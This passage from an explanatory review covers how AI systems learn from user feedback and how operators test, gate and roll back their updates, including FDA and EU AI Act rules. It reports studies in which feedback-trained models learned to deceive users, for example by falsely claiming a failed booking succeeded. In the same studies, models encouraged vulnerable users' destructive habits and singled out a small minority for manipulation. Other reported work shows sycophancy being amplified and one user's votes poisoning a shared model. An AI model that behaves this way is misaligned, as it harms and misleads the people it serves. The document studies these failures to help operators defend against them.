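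### Manipulation learned from feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown a more extreme version of this problem six months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in repeated rounds. In each round, other language models played the users and rated its answers, and training then favoured the highly rated answers.

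The model had already received safety training and behaved well in almost all test situations. Within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to earn approval, although its only exploration was random sampling. When simulated users wanted support for a destructive habit, it encouraged them. In another task, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

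In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this targeting because it gets the highest average rating. If these users rate encouragement +1 and honest advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse, targeting averages 1.00, compared with 0.96 for giving everyone honest advice and −0.96 for giving everyone encouragement. The gain over honest advice is only 0.04, so a chart of overall satisfaction would barely show it.

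Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding conversations from standard safety datasets did little, even at 75% of the training data, though it made the model look safer on benchmarks. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the false claims of success but left the model steering users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

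Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and they showed no difference when 2% of users were vulnerable. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 20 with vulnerable users. An operator can send the same request twice, once as a user who seems independent and once as a user who seems to depend on the assistant, and compare the advice. This works only if the operator includes the cue that the model has learned, so someone also needs to read highly rated conversations from the training data.

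The study used small models and only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. It shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but it does not estimate how often this happens in a product.

### Evidence from real ratings since then

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined how strongly real people reward agreement. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They first studied three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. In the dataset with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. In the weakest, the gap was 1.5 points. Much of it came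 from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as correct factual claims.

The results were less reassuring for wrong claims about morality or relationships. The gap for these claims was 23.4 points in favour of agreement on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers from competing models, but 2.3 points against agreement in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. The result depends on who gives the feedback and how the operator asks for it. A product's thumbs-up button is more like a public vote than a carefully collected judgement.

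*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a real product. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users, for instance by weakening their judgement, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Training on these ratings could therefore reinforce the behaviour, though the finding doesn't show that the ratings caused it.

A small preference in the data can also grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. Suppose a model accepts the premise in 10% of its answers to questions with a false premise, but in 30% of the top-scoring tenth of those answers. Training the model to reproduce only that tenth would triple the rate, even if accepting the premise earned a lower reward on average. Operators should therefore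 examine the highest-scoring answers as well as the average score.

Automatic judges have their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges instructed to reward values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judges were told to play these values down. They chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so the result is not an estimate for a typical judge. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without any training. A system that learns only by storing memories can therefore become more sycophantic.

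*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user's votes can change a feedback-trained model's behaviour for everyone. Operators should therefore limit how much any one account can contribute to an update.

### Four designs for learning from use

Ratings leave out most of what users tell a system. In a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, 26.5% of user messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHI, a method that trains models on users' written feedback. If a user replies that an answer needs statistics, the model rewrites the answer to include them, and training favours the rewrite over the original. For requests without a follow-up, the model writes 64 answers. A reward model, a network trained to predict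 human preferences, then picks the best and worst based on a summary of that user's past conversations.

Ten human judges preferred the answers from the two versions of RLHI to those of the starting model 73% and 74% of the time. The improvement depended heavily on filtering. Training on unfiltered rewrites raised the win rate in an automated test by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 23.4 after a reward model had removed the poor ones. The benefit therefore came from both the users' feedback and the reward model's filtering, and any bias in the reward model would affect which users' feedback the system learned from. The feedback was also off-policy, because Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with those of their own model but kept the users' original replies. Users were therefore often reacting to a different answer from the one in the training data.

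*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) omits the rewrite and compares the model's probabilities for its original answer with and without the user's reply in view. It then trains the model towards the probabilities computed with the reply. On real conversations, this improved instruction-following without reducing other capabilities.

Microsoft's Online Experiential Learning, which the first section described, turns logs into written lessons before it trains on them. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the first round of training raised the model's success rate from 7.5% to 21.4% with lessons, but only to 7.8% with the raw logs. Dong and colleagues also found that a small model learned more from its own experience than from a larger model's, reaching 31.1% rather than 22.7% in another game. When they checked for forgetting, the model followed ordinary written instructions almost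 as well as before. Training it instead on answers written by the version given the lessons caused a clear decline.

OpenClaw-RL (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on whatever follows each of its actions, such as a user's reply or an error message. A judge model scores the action 1, 0 or −1. If the reply also explains what to do differently, the judge turns it into a short hint, and training moves the model towards the answer it would give with that hint. Hints are rarer than scores but more informative.

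A test of one such system used three simulated users who shared a model. The model learned their preferences after an average of 10.3 conversations, compared with 14.5 for the better of two memory systems. With a separate model for each user, learning took 15.0 conversations, about the same as with memory. The models could easily satisfy these preferences without doing better work. One user wanted homework that did not look as if an AI had written it, another wanted feedback on homework to be at least 100 tokens long, and a third wanted comments with warm phrases such as "well done!". A model could satisfy the third user by learning to praise every pupil, whatever the quality of the homework.

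CLaaS, also from the first section, learns from an automatic checker that tests whether the model has followed its rules. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from a model's best score on earlier scenarios to its final score on them. The drop was 4.2 percentage points with the best training method, 8.3 with the worst, and 8.9 when the model relied only on examples in its context. All the scenarios came from the same task, so the figures don't measure whether the model got worse at other tasks.

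| Design | Source of feedback | Main gain | Check for forgetting | Check of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHI | Logged conversations with real users | Preferred to the starting model 73–74% of the time | No direct check, but scores on general benchmarks rose | None |
| Online Experiential Learning | Text from two simple games | Success in Sokoban rose from 7.5% to 21.4% in one round | Ability to follow instructions stayed close to its starting level | None |
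| OpenClaw-RL | Replies from simulated users | Adapted in 10.3 conversations, against 14.5 with memory | None in the main experiments | None in the main experiments |
| CLaaS | Automatic checker, with a model as attacker | Rule-following under attack rose from 27.2% to 75.2% | Lost 4.2 points on earlier scenarios | Rule-following under attack |

### What nobody measured

None of the four studies let real users talk to a model while it was learning from them. RLHI used real conversations, but from a fixed log, so users could not react to what the model had learned. Such reactions turned a preference for agreeable answers into a problem in GPT-4o and exposed Composer's loopholes.

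The studies also did not test whether learning made a model more sycophantic or manipulative, or whether it treated a vulnerable minority differently. CLaaS came closest to a safety test, but its results cover only resistance to attack. A model could improve on that measure by becoming less helpful to ordinary users, and Fallah and colleagues report no figures that would show whether this happened. Operators who adopt one of these designs need to add such tests, using questions and simulated users kept out of training.

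The four studies and Cursor's published results also don't show whether people were better off weeks after following a model's advice. Such outcomes are hard to use for training when updates are frequent. If a result takes four weeks to appear and the operator releases a checkpoint every five hours, the operator will have released about 134 newer versions by then, so the data are far from on-policy.

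Results that arrive too late to be used as a reward can still serve as a check. The operator can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on an older version for several months and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. For a coding assistant, the outcome might be the number of bugs later found in accepted code. If the newer versions earn better ratings but lead to more bugs, the reward is reinforcing the wrong behavior.

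## Approving, limiting and reversing updates

Comparing users' outcomes months later can show that an update was a mistake, but by then most users have received it. To stop a bad update earlier, an operator needs a release gate, which is a fixed series of checks between learning and release. The system can keep learning while users stay on the last version that passed.

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses |
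|---|---|---|
| Freeze a candidate | Nothing by itself, but it ties all later results to one version | Anything that changes after the freeze |
| Estimate its performance from logs | Large gains or losses in the recorded reward | Actions the old policy never took |
| Run fixed tests | Lost abilities and known faults | Problems that nobody wrote a test for |
| Run it in shadow | Crashes, delays and odd choices on live requests | The results of any action that differs from the old policy's |
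| Release it to a small random share | Changes in real outcomes | Rare or slow harm, and effects that need many users |
| Watch set measures | Any measure that crosses its limit | Harm that no measure covers |
| Widen or roll back | Effects of scale, or whether the problem goes away with the update | Damage already done |

The frozen copy has to include everything that affects behaviour. For a language-model agent, that means its instructions, memory, tools and filters as well as its weights. If the memory keeps growing during two weeks of approval testing, users will receive a version that nobody tested.

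### Estimating performance from logs

Suppose the old policy chose action A for 99% of requests and action B for 1%, at random, and the candidate would choose each half the time. A succeeds 70% of the time and B 80%, so the candidate's true success rate is 75%. The log consists almost entirely of A, so its plain average is 70.1%. Reweighting corrects for this by multiplying each result by

probability of the action under the candidate ÷ its probability under the old policy.

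Each use of B therefore counts 0.5/0.01 = 50 times, and each use of A about half a time. If 10,000 requests include 6,930 successes with A and 80 with B, the estimate is

(6,930 × 0.505 + 80 × 50)/10,000 = 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75.

This estimate is correct, but more than half of it comes from 100 uses of B. Its standard error is 4.4 percentage points, so the 10,000 logged requests give about as much precision as 96 live requests handled by the candidate. Capping the weights makes the estimate less variable but biases it. A cap of 10 would lower it to 43%.

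If the old policy never chose B, the log contains no evidence about B, but the formula still produces an estimate. With 7,000 successes from A at a weight of 0.5, that estimate is 35%, as if B always failed. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests. In the first example this lowers the standard error to about 2 points, but here it gives 70%, as if B were exactly as good as A. An operator can detect this gap in the log by averaging the weights, which should give a value close to 1 but here gives 0.5.

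*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) proves that reweighting works if the old policy gave each of the candidate's actions at least some minimum probability. The old policy did not have to be random. If one version always chose A for nine months and another always chose B for one month, the operator can treat the log as coming from a policy that chose B 10% of the time. This assumes the requests in that month were like those in the other nine.

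Reweighting is much less useful for long tasks, because the weights for each action multiply. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take each of ten logged actions, that session has a weight of 1,024, and a few such sessions can determine the whole estimate.

### High-confidence policy improvement

A good estimate may just be luck. High-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, limits the chance of accepting a policy that falls below a chosen standard. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses it as follows:

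1. Produce a candidate policy.
2. On test data, estimate the current policy's performance and compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's.
3. Adopt the candidate if its lower bound is higher than the current policy's estimate. Otherwise keep the current policy.
4. Use the policy that results as the standard for the next candidate.

The next table applies the rule to the candidate above, with a 95% lower bound (1.645 standard errors below the estimate). For simplicity, it treats the old policy's 70.1% as exact.

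| Logged requests | Uses of B | Estimate needed to pass | Chance that the candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 25 | 84.7% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 77.4% | 30% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 73.7% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 72.4% | 97% |

The candidate is almost 5 points better, but with 10,000 logged requests the rule rejects it 70% of the time. A rejection is therefore weak evidence against an update when the log has few examples of what the update would change. More exploration by the old policy helps more than a longer log. If the old policy had chosen B 20% of the time, the candidate would pass 98% of the time with 10,000 requests, even though its advantage would be only 3 points.

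The rule also accepts some bad updates. It compares the candidate with an estimate of the current policy's performance, so the test is too easy when that estimate happens to be too low. Each round has its own chance of error, so performance may not rise as steadily over successive rounds as *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* predicts. If 20 candidates in a row are very slightly worse than the current policy, the chance that at least one passes a 95% test is nearly 64%, even with fresh data each time.

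An operator with little data can accept part of an update instead. The method in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) restricts changes to combinations of situation and action that appear at least a set number of times in the log. Its guarantee depends on this minimum but not on the total number of situations and actions, whereas the guarantees of several earlier methods loosen as that total grows. With a minimum of 100, a customer-service system could change its answer to a common billing question but not to a question it has seen three times. The system's behaviour in rare situations then never improves unless it explores them in some other way.

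### Fixed tests and shadow running

Fixed tests are most informative when the operator compares results task by task. Suppose the old version passes 450 of 500 tasks. The new version also passes 450, but it fixes 20 old failures and breaks 20 tasks that used to work. The overall score is the same, but users who rely on the 20 broken tasks are worse off. However, blocking an update if any task breaks is too strict for a system with random outputs. If each of the 450 tasks passes 99% of the time, even an unchanged version has only a 1% chance of passing them all again. The operator should repeat the failed tasks before blocking a release.

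Tests cover only what their writers thought of. For example, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. Tests also become less reliable as developers learn from the results, so the operator should withhold some tests from the developers.

In shadow running, the candidate receives copies of live requests and chooses an action for each, but only the old policy's actions take effect. The operator has to block the candidate from doing anything with real consequences, such as sending an email or writing to a database.

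Suppose the old policy succeeds on 7,000 of 10,000 requests. The candidate would have acted differently on 800 of them, and the old policy got 400 of those right. On the other 9,200 requests the two policies act alike, so the candidate would have had the same 6,600 successes. Its overall success rate is therefore between 66% and 74%, depending on how many of the 800 it would have got right. People can narrow this range by judging the candidate's actions on a sample of the 800.

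Shadow running reveals less about tasks with many steps. Once the candidate chooses a different action from the old policy, the live task continues from the old policy's action, so later steps no longer show what the candidate would have faced. If the two policies differ on 8% of steps, they choose the same action at every step of a 20-step task only 19% of the time.

### Limited release and rollback

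Releasing the candidate to a random share of users is the first step that shows how people respond to it. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the candidate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 70% to 68%, the operator needs about 4,300 requests to the candidate, which takes a little over four days. By the rule of three, putting an upper limit on the rate of a rare harm takes much longer.

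A small release can also be misleading when users compete for the same resource. If a new driver-matching policy serves 1% of riders and gives them better drivers by taking those drivers from the other 99%, its advantage will disappear once it serves everyone.

The operator should choose the measures and their limits before the release, because people are tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards. The number of people harmed depends on how many use the update and on how long it takes to detect the problem and reverse the release. Suppose a system handles 100,000 requests a day, an update causes harm in one request in 1,000, and detection and rollback take a total of three days. A full release then causes 300 cases of harm, and a 1% release causes three. But the operator may take longer to notice a problem that causes so few cases.

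Restoring a model's old weights does not undo the other effects of a bad update. Emails sent by the bad version stay sent, and memories it wrote remain in the store unless someone removes them. Its logs can also enter the next round of training, so the operator should mark them and decide whether to exclude them. The restored version may also fail if the database format has changed since it last ran. Operators should therefore practise a rollback before they need one.

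### How small losses accumulate

Small permitted losses can add up over many updates, as they do when each new policy becomes the next baseline. Statisticians call this bio-creep in drug trials where each new drug need only be "not much worse" than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for a diagnostic program judged on sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

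In the first simulation, the proposed updates alternately lowered one measure and then the other by 2.5 points, each time raising the measure they didn't lower by 1.25. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every pair left both measures 1.25 points lower. In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the approved version at the end.

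| Approval rule | Steady decline (start: 78.8%) | Rises and falls (start: 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version with the fixed original prevented most of the steady decline, but it failed in the second simulation. Once the program had improved, the original was so low a standard that almost any later version passed, and the program lost much of what it had gained. Comparing with every approved version worked in both cases. It also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds, by giving each test a small part of a shared allowance for errors.

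The stricter rule delays good updates. When every candidate was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under the stricter rule, 77.1% when comparing only with the latest version and 79.0% when approving everything. Feng and colleagues note that the stricter rule can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest that experts could review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

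These results assume that the better version stays better. When the ranking of versions changed over time, the strict rule had an average sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such rules control errors only if the data come from the same source throughout. An operator can check for changes by repeatedly rerunning old versions on recent data. If their ranking keeps changing, past comparisons are a poor guide to the next approval.

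### When an update invalidates safety evidence

Safety test results for one version may not apply to the next, even if the update has nothing to do with safety. Suppose a delivery robot enters a crowded doorway on one trip in 10,000 and hits someone 10% of those times, or one collision per 100,000 trips. An update teaches it a shorter route that uses the doorway on one trip in 100. The robot handles doorways as before, so a doorway test gives the same result, but collisions are now 100 times as frequent.

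Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, survey robots that improve themselves from experience and describe several ways in which old evidence can lapse:

- An update can change which situations the robot gets into, as in the example.
- A new vision component can change the signals that a failure detector relies on, so the detector needs recalibration on data from the updated robot.
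- A new control interface can make a backup controller's commands invalid.
- The surroundings or the hardware can change, so that an earlier version is no longer safe either.

Safeguards can also hide a decline in the policy, because a filter that corrects dangerous actions before the robot carries them out may prevent the accidents that would have revealed it. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise logging the actions the policy proposed as well as those the robot carried out. A rising rate of corrections is a warning, and raising the alarm threshold to reduce interventions would conceal it.

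The survey distinguishes accepting an update, which makes it the starting point for further learning, from releasing it, which permits it to operate under stated conditions. An update can deserve acceptance but not release. Release requires evidence about the policy, sensors, monitor and backup controller together. Repeating every test after each update may be too slow, and tests on a physical robot can do harm. The survey therefore proposes identifying which assumptions an update has changed and retesting only what depends on them. In the example, the operator would compare how often each version enters each kind of place before reusing the doorway result.

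This proposal is an unproven research direction. Most studies in the survey test a single component, and there is little evidence about safety over many updates. Selective retesting also depends on someone noticing which assumptions have changed. If an update changes the approval procedure itself, that procedure can't be used to judge the update. Zhou and colleagues recommend that an evaluator outside the system compare the robots produced by the old and new procedures.

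### Change control plans in the United States

American law lets regulators approve some updates to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The current guidance for AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Under the version issued in December 2024, a plan should contain three parts:

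- **A description of modifications** lists each planned change, its expected effect on performance and how often updates will occur. It also states whether they will be automatic and whether every device will receive the same one.
- **A modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance, and deliver and monitor updates.
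- **An impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends testing each update against the original device and the last modified version. This would catch a sudden drop or a slow decline below the original. But if the criteria allow small losses, a device that had improved from 70% to 80% could fall back to 70% in small steps without failing either test. A manufacturer can catch this decline by also testing each update against the best earlier version.

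Under the guidance, the protocol should rule out releasing an update that fails its tests if the manufacturer can't resolve the failure. Rollback appears only as a question for manufacturers to consider. The guidance covers devices that update automatically, but recommends that manufacturers set clear limits on such updates and discuss them with the agency first. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and departing from the plan can lead to seizure of the device or an injunction.

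One recent example is Heartvue.Proton, software that measures the heart's dimensions, volumes and blood flow on MRI scans. Hodson (2026), in *Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform*, reports that the software's FDA clearance, announced in September 2026, includes a change control plan. The plan lets the company improve its models within set bounds without a new submission for each update. A physician reviews every result.

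Other regulators may also adopt such plans. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for doing so. Rules for devices based on generative AI are less settled. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risks of these devices and monitor them after release.

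### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two provisions on high-risk systems that keep learning after release. One of them, Article 15, requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. A lending system creates one if it refuses most applicants from a district, collects almost no repayment data there and so keeps refusing them. Testing each update on the system's own log would not reveal the problem.

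Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market and again after any substantial modification. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. As with the FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical devices, the provider has to know the limits of future learning before release.

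The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these provisions from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the dates that apply.
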